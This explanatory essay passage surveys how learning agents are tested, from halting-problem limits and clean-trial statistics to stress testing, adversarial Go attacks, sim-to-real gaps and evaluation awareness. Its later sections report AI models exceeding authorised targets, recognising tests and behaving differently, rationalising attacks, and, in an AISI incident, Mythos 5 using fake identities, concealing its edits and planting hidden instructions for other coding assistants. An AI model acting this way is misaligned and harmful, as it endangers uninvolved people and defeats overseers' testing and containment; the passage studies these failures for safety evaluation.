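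No checker can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will harm people. Given any program T, a second program can run T in isolation and then do something harmful if T stops. The second program is harmful exactly when T stops, so a checker that could always detect harm could also solve Turing's halting problem, which is impossible.

Suppose a program searches for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture about whole numbers and opens a dam's floodgates if it finds one. Nobody could tell whether the program is dangerous without settling the conjecture.

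Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any property of what programs do, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. No algorithm can decide such a property correctly for every program. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's description, such as whether it has more than 100 states.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) objects that the containment proof rules out only a method that works for every program, while a designer needs an answer about one. The busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues discuss themselves, shows that people can settle an individual case even when no method settles them all. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most marks on a blank tape before stopping, and no algorithm can identify it for every size. In 2016 Alfonseca and colleagues reported that about 40 programs with five states were still unresolved.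 By 2024 an online collaboration had resolved all of them and proved that the record holder, found in 1989, could not be beaten.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes an important class of programs to which the theorem does not apply. A neural network of fixed size always finishes its calculation, so if its input is L bits long, someone can check its output for all 2ᴸ inputs. The agent that guards ten office computers receives ten bits, one alert per machine, so its designers could list its response to all 1,024 observations in well under a second. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, about 10²³⁶, so checking a network's output for every such picture is possible in theory but not in practice.

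An agent also runs its network repeatedly, and a series of acceptable outputs can add up to an unacceptable result. Melo and colleagues point out that such a loop may never end, which brings undecidability back. They would force it to end, for example with a counter that stops the agent after a fixed number of steps.

In reply, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the safety of one fixed, finite system is decidable, although the calculation may be too long to carry out. However, no algorithm can certify safety across all finite systems, or determine in general whether a certified system will still be safe after it modifies itself. Designers can still freeze an agent, or check each new version before switching it on.

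Melo and colleagues conclude that designers should build AI from parts with proven properties instead of trying to verify an arbitrary system afterwards. The theorem gives this restrict-first conclusion only modest support, because explore-first designers can also choose a fixed network, train it freely, freeze it and then examine it. Their main obstacle is the effort the examination takes.

### Proofs that cover every reachable state

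A proof is the most demanding examination that can still succeed. *Co-simulation-based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three tasks that people often call testing. Testing checks selected cases, verification proves that every possible behaviour of a model meets a requirement, and falsification searches for a single case that violates the requirement.

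For a finite system, verification can be simple. Let S₀ be the set of possible starting states, π the trained policy and w a disturbance, such as an attack on one more machine. A program repeatedly adds every state that the system could reach in one more step:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∪ { f(x, π(x), w) : x in Sₖ, w within stated bounds }

When a round adds no new states, the set contains every state the system can reach. If none of them is a failure state, the policy cannot fail in that model, however it was trained and however strange its methods are.

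Ten computers, each on or off and each clean or infected, have 4¹⁰ joint states, again about a million, which a laptop can check one by one. A hundred computers have about 10⁶⁰, which is too many to check. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) notes that engineers therefore tend to simplify the model or verify only part of the system, so any proof applies only to that simplified model or part. Automated theorem provers can sometimes avoid visiting every state, but a failure to find a proof doesn't show whether the system is safe.

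### How many clean trials are enough

If a proof is out of reach, designers can run the agent many times and count failures. Suppose each trial is independent and fails with probability p. The chance that n trials all go well is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If this is 5% or less, then an agent with a failure rate of p or higher would produce such a clean record at most one time in twenty. Statisticians then say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most p. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05 for n gives

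n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The sign flips because ln(1 − p) is negative. For small p the answer is close to 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures that rate allows in a million uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 | 1 |

In the air-strike wargame, where a mission takes three or four seconds to simulate, one computer could run 2,995 trials in about three hours and three million in roughly four months. Simulation can therefore establish a moderately low failure rate quickly, but that may not be low enough. If none of the 2,995 trials fails, the result is still compatible with about 1,000 failures in a million uses. Even a failure rate of one in a million leaves a 63% chance of at least one failure over a million uses.

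People could use the formula to define "sufficient" in a contract, as long as they specify the failure, the rate, the confidence level and the conditions. The formula has several limitations.

Showing that an agent's failure rate is at most 0.1% takes 2,995 trials if there are no failures and about 4,740 if there is one. Designers who fix the fault behind a failure have changed the agent, so they should start counting again from zero. They should also start again if the agent has learned something since the test.

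Selecting agents by their test results also makes a clean record weaker evidence of a low failure rate. Suppose designers let twenty agents explore freely, test each one 59 times and keep those with no failures. If all twenty fail 5% of the time, on average one will pass by luck. This is a natural way to run an explore-first programme, so the selected agents need a new set of trials.

The trials must also resemble real use. Three thousand runs of the same five scenarios are weak evidence about a sixth, and errors in the simulator affect every run in the same way. A learner that avoids a promising plan also never collects trials of it, as Bagci and colleagues found in Basin Ridge.

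### Searching for likely failures

Most random trials are uneventful, which makes them an inefficient way to find failures. Adaptive stress testing searches for failures directly. It uses reinforcement learning to train a second agent to make the system being tested fail, by controlling things such as the wind, sensor noise and the movements of other vehicles.

Making a system fail is often too easy. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into your lane at the last moment, which no self-driving system could survive. They therefore look for the most likely path to a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes the usual reward, which has these parts:

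- at each step, the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance
- 0 at the end of the run if the system failed
- −d at the end of the run if it did not, where d is how far it was from failing

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total is higher for failures that could plausibly happen. Ten disturbances with a probability of 0.5 each lower the total by 6.9 points, while ten with a probability of 0.1 each lower it by 23. The searching agent can use the miss distance to tell whether it is getting closer to a failure, which random sampling does not allow.

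Lee and colleagues used this search method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to warn pilots of impending mid-air collisions. They searched for near-collisions between two and three simulated aircraft and reported the scenarios to the development team. They also ran ACAS X beside its predecessor, TCAS, and searched for encounters in which only the new system failed. Designers could compare a learning agent with its previous version in the same way after every update. The search needs no access to the system's internal workings, so it also works on neural networks.

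Sitorus and colleagues published a version for ships in November 2026. Their searching agent steers several other vessels at once towards a ship with an automatic collision-avoidance system, and loses reward for abrupt turns that no real captain would make. It sees only part of the simulation, so they gave it a memory of earlier observations. The trained searcher worked in different traffic situations, and still worked after they swapped the collision-avoidance system for another version. Repeated testing could therefore take much less work, because designers would not have to train a new searcher for each new agent they test.

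Simulations can also guide a small number of expensive real tests. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses simulated trials to predict where the real system will fail, corrects the prediction with each real result, and favours scenarios that are realistic and unlike those already tried. In driving, robot-arm and four-legged-robot tasks, the method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling. This is useful, but even in the best case, a problem that needs three million trials would remain a large one.

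The clean-trials formula doesn't apply to this kind of search, because the formula assumes that trials are random draws from normal use, and a searcher picks them on purpose. Running 2,995 hard cases without a failure is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the failure rate is below 0.1% or any other number.

### Estimating rare outputs of language models

Researchers can search for harmful outputs from a language model and still estimate how likely they are. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) begin by showing why a single answer per question is a poor test. They put 313 harmful requests to five small, openly available models that developers had trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked 10,000 times.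 For the safest model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Another model marked the 10,000 answers to each request, so even a very low error rate could distort the results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, most requests would have at least one flagged answer even if every answer were harmless. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the marker did better than that, but marking errors may still have affected the exact figures.

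Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues made an unsafe copy of each model by adjusting its internal activity. They sampled from the copy and weighted each answer by how much less likely the original was to write it:

weight = probability under the original / probability under the copy

Importance sampling estimates how often a model gives harmful answers by sampling from a copy that gives them more often, then correcting for the difference. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the copy are harmful, and the copy was 1,000 times more likely than the original to give each one. The estimated rate for the original is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's internals and works well only if the copy misbehaves in the same ways the original would.

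A model's users will also ask questions that no tester has asked. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad the worst question will be in a much larger set. They measure the probability p that each test question produces the unwanted behaviour, convert it to a score

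ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how many questions it takes to meet one that bad. Extending the line gives the forecast.

For example, suppose the worst question in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. On the straight line, the worst in 10,000 would have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60. A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

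Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their settings for the worst question, the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Because the forecast uses only ten data points, it depends a good deal on which questions are in the test. It also assumes that later questions come from the same source as the test questions, which is not true of a new kind of attack.

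### Maps of what an agent can do

All of these methods require someone to define failure in advance. Explore-first designers also want to see solutions nobody imagined, good or bad, so they need a method that comes closer to mapping the solution space.

Quality-diversity search produces a map of the solution space. In its best-known form, MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, people choose a few features of behaviour and divide the range of each to form a grid. The program randomly changes a policy it already has, simulates the result, and finds the cell that matches the new policy's behaviour. It keeps the new policy if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the policy already there. After many rounds, the grid shows the best policy found for each kind of behaviour.

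For the ten office computers, designers might group policies by the number of machines switched off at the end of a run, from 0 to 10, and the number of repairs, in ten bands. A person could look through the resulting grid of 110 cells in an afternoon, instead of facing 21^1,024 separate policies. The policy that turns everything off would appear in the corner of the grid with its suspicious score of +9.

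Mouret, Clune and two colleagues used the method on a six-legged robot, sorting gaits by the share of time each foot touched the ground. It found about 13,000 ways of walking. In one of them, the feet never touched the ground, which looked impossible until the researchers saw that the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows. An ordinary learner's reward, based only on speed, would not have favored keeping that gait.

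A map shows only the features people chose. If some of the network defender's policies delete log files, and nobody made deletion a feature, those policies sit in the same cells as policies that don't. An empty cell may mean that the behaviour is impossible or that the search missed it.

Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Clune proposed automated capability discovery in 2025 to remove the need to choose features. One language model invents tasks for another, checks how well the other model does them, and uses the results to invent tasks unlike the earlier ones. The researchers then group thousands of tasks into areas of strength and weakness. This covers a wider range of tasks than a human test writer could, but the model that invents the tasks also has blind spots, and the tested model may share them if both come from the same family.

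Quality-diversity search can map an agent's weaknesses too. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for varied situations that defeat a game-playing agent. It is fast because it doesn't have to train an opponent. Researchers studying the game of Go did train opponents, and their results show how much even extensive simulation can miss.

### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

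KataGo is a freely available Go program that learns mainly by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did, and plays far better than any human. By 2022 it had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, a Go AI. These attackers played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could look up how it would respond to any position, but could not see or change its network.

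The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, or without looking ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, which stopped the trick completely.

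A second run of the attack exposed a more serious weakness in KataGo. The new attacker lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. This attacker won over 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

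The attackers play Go so badly that human amateurs beat them easily. But experts who studied the ring attack learned to do it themselves and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

Self-play probably missed this because both players had the same blind spot. If each copy rates a ring as safe, neither is likely to attack one, so the mistake seldom loses a training game. KataGo could have played millions more games against itself or strong humans and kept an almost spotless record. The clean-trials formula would then have given a tiny failure rate, which would have been correct for those opponents but useless for predicting results against someone looking for a weakness.

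KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that repair and two new ones. In one, attacker and defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced the type of neural network, in case the old type caused the blind spot. The table shows how new attackers did when each program searched 65,536 positions per move.

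| Repair | Games won by the attacker |
| --- | --- |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | 42% |
| Different type of network | 78% |

The repairs gave KataGo some protection. After it trained on ring positions, the original attacker's win rate fell to zero. But after further training, which took 8% of the computing used for the defence, that attacker won 92% of games with a slight variation on its old strategy. The final defender in the arms race beat every earlier attacker most of the time. A newly trained attacker won only 4% of games against it when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move, but 81% when it searched 512.

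The programs seem to have learned to defend against the particular rings they had seen. A human beginner who has had the trick explained once can handle any such ring. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. An attacker using it won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at a low level of search. They think a program trained against a large enough variety of attacks might become robust, but in the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, so later versions may be stronger.

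Even in Go, which is well suited to free learning, the dangerous behaviour was found only when someone used computing power to search for it. A useful definition of "sufficient" for any agent with opponents would therefore include the size of the attack it must survive, for instance as a share of the computing power used to train it. A test team with 1% of the computing power used to train KataGo would have found the passing attack but probably missed the ring attack.

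## When simulated behaviour does not carry over to the real world

A computer can reproduce the rules of Go exactly, yet a weakness in the Go program KataGo went unnoticed until somebody trained an opposing program to look for it. Simulations of roads, robots and computer networks are only approximate. Behaviour that looks good in a simulation can fail in the real world because the simulator is wrong, the system can tell that it is being tested, the system changes afterwards, or the simulation was never properly isolated.

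### The simulation gap

The simulation gap is the difference between a simulation and the real world, which can make behaviour learned in simulation fail outside it. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, considers some gap inevitable because no simulation models every relevant feature of the world. Agents trained in simulation also tend to exploit the simulator's errors, as OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents did when they learned to ride boxes.

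Hicks and colleagues divide the gap between simulation and reality for autonomous network defenders into two parts. The virtualisation gap covers the simulated machines, users and attackers. The modelling gap covers what the agent can observe, which actions it can take, how time passes and what the agent is rewarded for. A perfect copy of a network would close only the virtualisation gap.

Some simulators give the agent what Hicks and colleagues call "magic" observations, such as a direct report of which machines an attacker controls. Real defenders have only alerts, and some of those are false. Suppose the agent guarding ten office computers trained on perfect reports and learned to restore any machine that raises an alert. In the simulator, it scores −5.5 over 100 steps with five break-ins. On a real network where each machine also raises a false alert in 2% of steps, it would restore healthy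 machines about 20 times, and its score would fall to −27.5. An agent trained with false alerts might have learned to wait for a second alert before restoring a machine.

Many simulators also misrepresent timing. The attacker, the users and the defender take turns, while on a real network they all act at once and a single scan may take minutes. A defender trained against simulated attackers that always follow the same plan copes badly when attackers change their plan. If the simulation leaves out ordinary users, the agent may learn to protect the network by blocking their traffic.

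Even a change in network size can make a trained agent unusable. The ten-computer policy takes ten inputs and chooses among 21 actions, so it doesn't fit a network with an eleventh machine, which needs 11 inputs and 23 actions. Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, avoided this problem with a design that summarises any network at a fixed length and chooses from a fixed set of actions. One trained agent could then defend several network segments of different sizes without retraining. They showed this only in a simulator, although a fairly realistic one.

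Some agents trained in simulators have also worked outside them. Nyberg and colleagues' defenders learned in a simulator and still beat a fixed rule on 37 virtual machines. A British defence research programme tried to move an agent from a simulator called PrimAITE to PalisAIDE, a test system built from virtual machines and real hardware. According to Hicks and colleagues, the transfer had some success but needed a lot of engineering to deal with mismatches between the two systems.

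### Randomisation and calibration

Designers who don't know the exact properties of the real surroundings can train the agent in many slightly different simulators. This is domain randomisation. If ξ stands for the simulator's settings, such as friction or the delay before an alert arrives, training looks for the policy π that does best on average over random settings:

maximise E over ξ of J(π, ξ)

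where J is the expected total reward. A policy that copes with thousands of different simulators has a good chance of coping with reality, provided that reality resembles some of them.

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz et al., 2018) gives an early measurement of the benefit of randomising a simulation's physics. OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a block to a series of requested positions. The real hand typically managed 13 turns in a row after training with randomised physics, and none after training without it. Randomisation also increased the training needed from about three years of simulated experience to about a hundred.

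Randomisation can also make a policy too cautious. A policy trained on brakes ranging from 2 to 5 m/s² has to plan for the weakest, like the safety filter that held a vehicle to 8.9 m/s at 20 m from a wall. Calibration on real data reduces this excess caution. Suppose a test driver brakes from 10 m/s and stops after 12.5 m. Since a = v²/2s, the brakes deliver 4 m/s². If the designers then randomise only between 3.8 and 4.2 m/s², the safe speed at 20 m rises to 12.3 m/s. But the narrower range is also more likely to be wrong, because a test on a dry road gives little information about braking on ice.

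For complicated machines, designers can train a neural network to correct the simulator. In *ASAP* (2025), Tairan He and colleagues taught a humanoid robot athletic movements in simulation, ran them on the real robot, and recorded where its motion differed from the simulation. They trained a network to adjust each action inside the simulator until the simulated robot moved like the real one, then continued training the robot in the corrected simulator. The robot followed its intended movements more closely afterwards. Collecting the data overheated motors and damaged two robots.

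The agent had to act in the real world while only partly trained, before the simulator was accurate enough to finish training it, which complicates the explore-first approach.

Hicks and colleagues recommend checking a simulator against a more realistic system at every stage, comparing the observations, the effects of actions and the rewards. Researchers often skip such checks. Several groups have found fundamental faults in the simulator used in the second CAGE challenge. The developers of a rival simulator listed six, including inadequate attackers and the lack of any realistic system to compare it with. Success in that simulator is therefore weak evidence that a defender would work on a real network.

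### The evolved radio

Randomisation and calibration adjust quantities that designers already knew to include. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002), Jon Bird and Paul Layzell describe a factor they encountered that nobody had included.

In one experiment, researchers wanted a computer to design an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The computer controlled switches that connected transistors on a real circuit board. It tried random settings, measured the output, kept the settings that came closest to the target, changed them slightly and tried again.

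One successful circuit had become a radio that picked up the rhythm from nearby computers instead of generating it. The metal tracks on the board acted as an aerial, and the transistors amplified the computers' signals.

An ordinary circuit simulator would never have produced this solution. It calculates the currents through a list of components, which doesn't include the air in the room or the computer on the next desk. More runs would not help, because the solution isn't in the simulated solution space. Designers could add radio waves to the simulator, but they would first have to suspect that radio waves mattered. Barrington cites the circuit as an example of a real-world solution that simulation cannot discover.

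The radio was also a case of reward hacking, since an oscillator that depends on someone else's computer has little practical use. The timing is a concern for explore-first designers, who may map everything a system can do in simulation, set limits accordingly, and then let it keep learning on real hardware that offers options they did not map.

### When a system recognises the test

A system doesn't need to be clever to behave differently in a test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how the researcher Charles Ofria bred small programs that copied themselves with random mutations. Ofria wanted to keep them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he measured each new mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

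Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then rose. The programs had evolved to recognise the test environment by its inputs and to stop copying while they were in it. When Ofria gave the test inputs like those of the main environment, some programs evolved to speed up only at random, so some of them passed. Ofria solved the problem by measuring speed in the main environment itself.

None of these programs could plan. The test removed the mutants that showed the fault during testing and left those that didn't. Designers who train many agents, test them and discard those that misbehave apply the same kind of selection.

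Awareness of a test can bias a result in either direction. Let a be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it takes the situation for real, b the rate when it recognises a test, and q the share of test runs in which it recognises one. The measured rate is

(1 − q)a + qb

If a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of them, a true misbehaviour rate of 10% will appear as 1%. If it instead treats a simulation as a game in which nobody can get hurt, it will misbehave more often there than in the real world, and the test will exaggerate the danger.

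The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found signs of both problems when it tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). Each challenge named a target that the model was allowed to attack and began with a summary of failed attempts. The researchers checked whether the model would instead slip malicious code into an unrelated software project, which is a supply-chain attack. They also checked the model's private reasoning for statements that its surroundings were fake.

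| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because the model was usually right that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have behaved better on the real internet. But the attacks were outside its instructions even if the exercise was a simulation.

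The low figures for the newest Anthropic models have the opposite problem. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended, in only 2% of runs. Its successors did so much more often. They may be better behaved, or they may be better at noticing when they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell which. Anthropic and AISI disagree on this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

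Two tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. OpenAI's own evaluation measures how often a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rate of 0% for GPT-6 Astra and 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards. In AISI's scenarios, Astra attacked outsiders more than four times as often as Sol. The tests differ in many ways, so both results may be right, but a designer who had seen only one test would have based the decision about which model needed tighter limits on that test's ranking.

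More realistic tests would help, but they are difficult to make. In April 2026 AISI put an agent in a sandbox and took steps to keep it from knowing where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. They have good reason to, because some models also say they are in a simulation during real use. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test. Simulations can therefore give stronger evidence that a language model needs restrictions than that it doesn't.

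### When the system changes after the test

An agent that keeps learning after its release has to keep exploring, and some of the actions it tries will be bad. Suppose the agent guarding the ten computers acts once a minute and picks a random action 1% of the time. Ten of its 21 actions switch a machine off, so it would randomly switch off a machine about seven times a day. Designers can stop the exploration, but then the agent may never find a good response to a new kind of attack.

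The agent may also learn from people who want it to misbehave. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch after users taught it to post racist messages. Barrington gives Tay and Meta's BlenderBot 3 as examples of systems that learned from data their makers no longer controlled.

Barrington proposes absolute prohibitions on a few extremely harmful acts. The system would obey them however much reward it expected from breaking them. This would restrict the system from the start but leave most of the solution space open for it to explore in the real world. It would lose little, because the prohibited acts are almost never the best choice. The proposal depends on people being able to describe the acts precisely, and Barrington accepts that a badly worded prohibition would have loopholes.

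Freezing the agent avoids these problems until its owner replaces it with a better one. AISI's cyber ranges show how quickly a replacement can make old results obsolete. One range, *The Last Ones*, is a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack on it.

| Result published in 2026 | Model | Range | Complete attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
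| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 attempts |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 attempts |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | All 12 runs |

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. The next best model averaged 16 of the 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial equipment, but Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version completed it a month later.

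Zero Energy was supposed to be much harder. It has stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Building the range took five months, and both Astra models beat it the first time AISI tested them. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI's chief executive had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

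The models had advantages that a real attacker would lack. The tests ran with safeguards off and no security team watching, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Even so, anyone who had set limits for OpenAI's models based on Sol's failures would have needed new limits for its successor.

Conclusions about a single model can also go out of date. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. In December the same model beat Zero Energy every time it finished a run, though the targets were different and AISI's setup was easier in some respects. A model can also do more when somebody spends more on running it. In April, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit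 of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and AISI expected it to improve further with a larger budget.

One round of simulation is therefore never sufficient. Some laws require a new assessment after a major change to a system, but a larger computing budget may change what even an unmodified system can do.

### When the simulation is not sealed

In July 2026 AISI ran hacking challenges 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a skilled human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) places these in nine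 of the model's 43 runs.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, proposed a harmful change, and created several fake identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people files and messages carrying malicious code, and left hidden instructions where other people's AI coding assistants might follow them.

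Another agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and reused the accounts it had left behind. This connected runs that the testers had meant to keep separate.

The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm. A general security alarm eventually detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff shut everything down within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had gone on for up to three days.

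AISI had left the internet open, so the agents had not broken out of anything. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible without going out of bounds. That explains only part of what happened, since agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told them to stay off the internet or leave outsiders alone because it thought models with alignment training did not need such instructions.

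### Replaying the incident

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as characters in the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether better information would have stopped it by recreating the moment before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary the model was working from, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. A simulator supplied the results of all the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

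When asked directly after about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

That is worse than what Ying and colleagues found in office tasks, where putting the limits back into the summary ended the violations. The hacking tasks were harder, and the model had already spent a long time on this line of attack. Järviniemi and colleagues also point out that real instructions would often come directly from the operator, and a model might take those more seriously than a note in a summary.

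The model's reasons were poor. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project's maintainer was an AI agent, although a human who uses a coding assistant would have the same file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, though they had little direct information about that training.

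Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The exception, Opus 5.5, also showed more signs of suspecting a test. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often for its results to mean much. Because the models' answers often didn't match their actions, explore-first designers can't find out what an agent will do by asking it.

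### The wall around the test

A test system can also be connected to the internet by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth case, which dates from January 2026 and was not discovered until August. A developer may therefore not know for months that an agent has been exploring the real world. A further search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

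Designers can let an agent try anything in a test only if the results of a bad attempt stay inside the test environment, so even free exploration depends on one restriction. They have to build that containment before they know what the agent can do, just as designers who restrict first have to set limits before they know. AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

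Containing an agent takes less foresight than limiting what it can learn, because unplugging a cable works whatever the agent has learned. But a more capable agent may still need stronger containment. AISI accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and says it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

Cutting agents off from the internet also widens the simulation gap. AISI opened the connection because an attacker without the internet is less realistic, and testers can't see what a completely sealed agent would do with real services. The institute is now building finer controls on what its agents can reach, and monitoring that can block an action during a test. Both restrict use but don't stop the agent from learning.

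### Trials in the real world

Supporters of exploring first can reply that a system can move from simulation to full release in stages. It starts in real surroundings with limited reach, which is extended as evidence accumulates. DARPA's machine-learning fighter pilots flew a real aircraft with human safety pilots on board, and the US Army's network agents start in a sandbox and move gradually into the live network.

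Real-world trials solve part of this problem because, like Ofria's final method, they measure behaviour in the environment where the system actually runs. A vehicle tested on a road uses its real brakes, and a network defender tested in one office gets real false alerts. An evolved circuit that depends on a neighbour's computer will stop working when somebody tests it in another building. Trials also give designers the data they need to correct their simulators.

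Staged trials work less well against test awareness, because a model may suspect a test during the trial too, especially if the monitoring is unusual. An agent that changes would have to repeat the stages after each important update. A trial can also be too short to reveal much. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it first gave access to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend it to all its paying users within days. OpenAI had delayed Astra in August 2026 because of its hacking ability and gave approved defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol in the meantime, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

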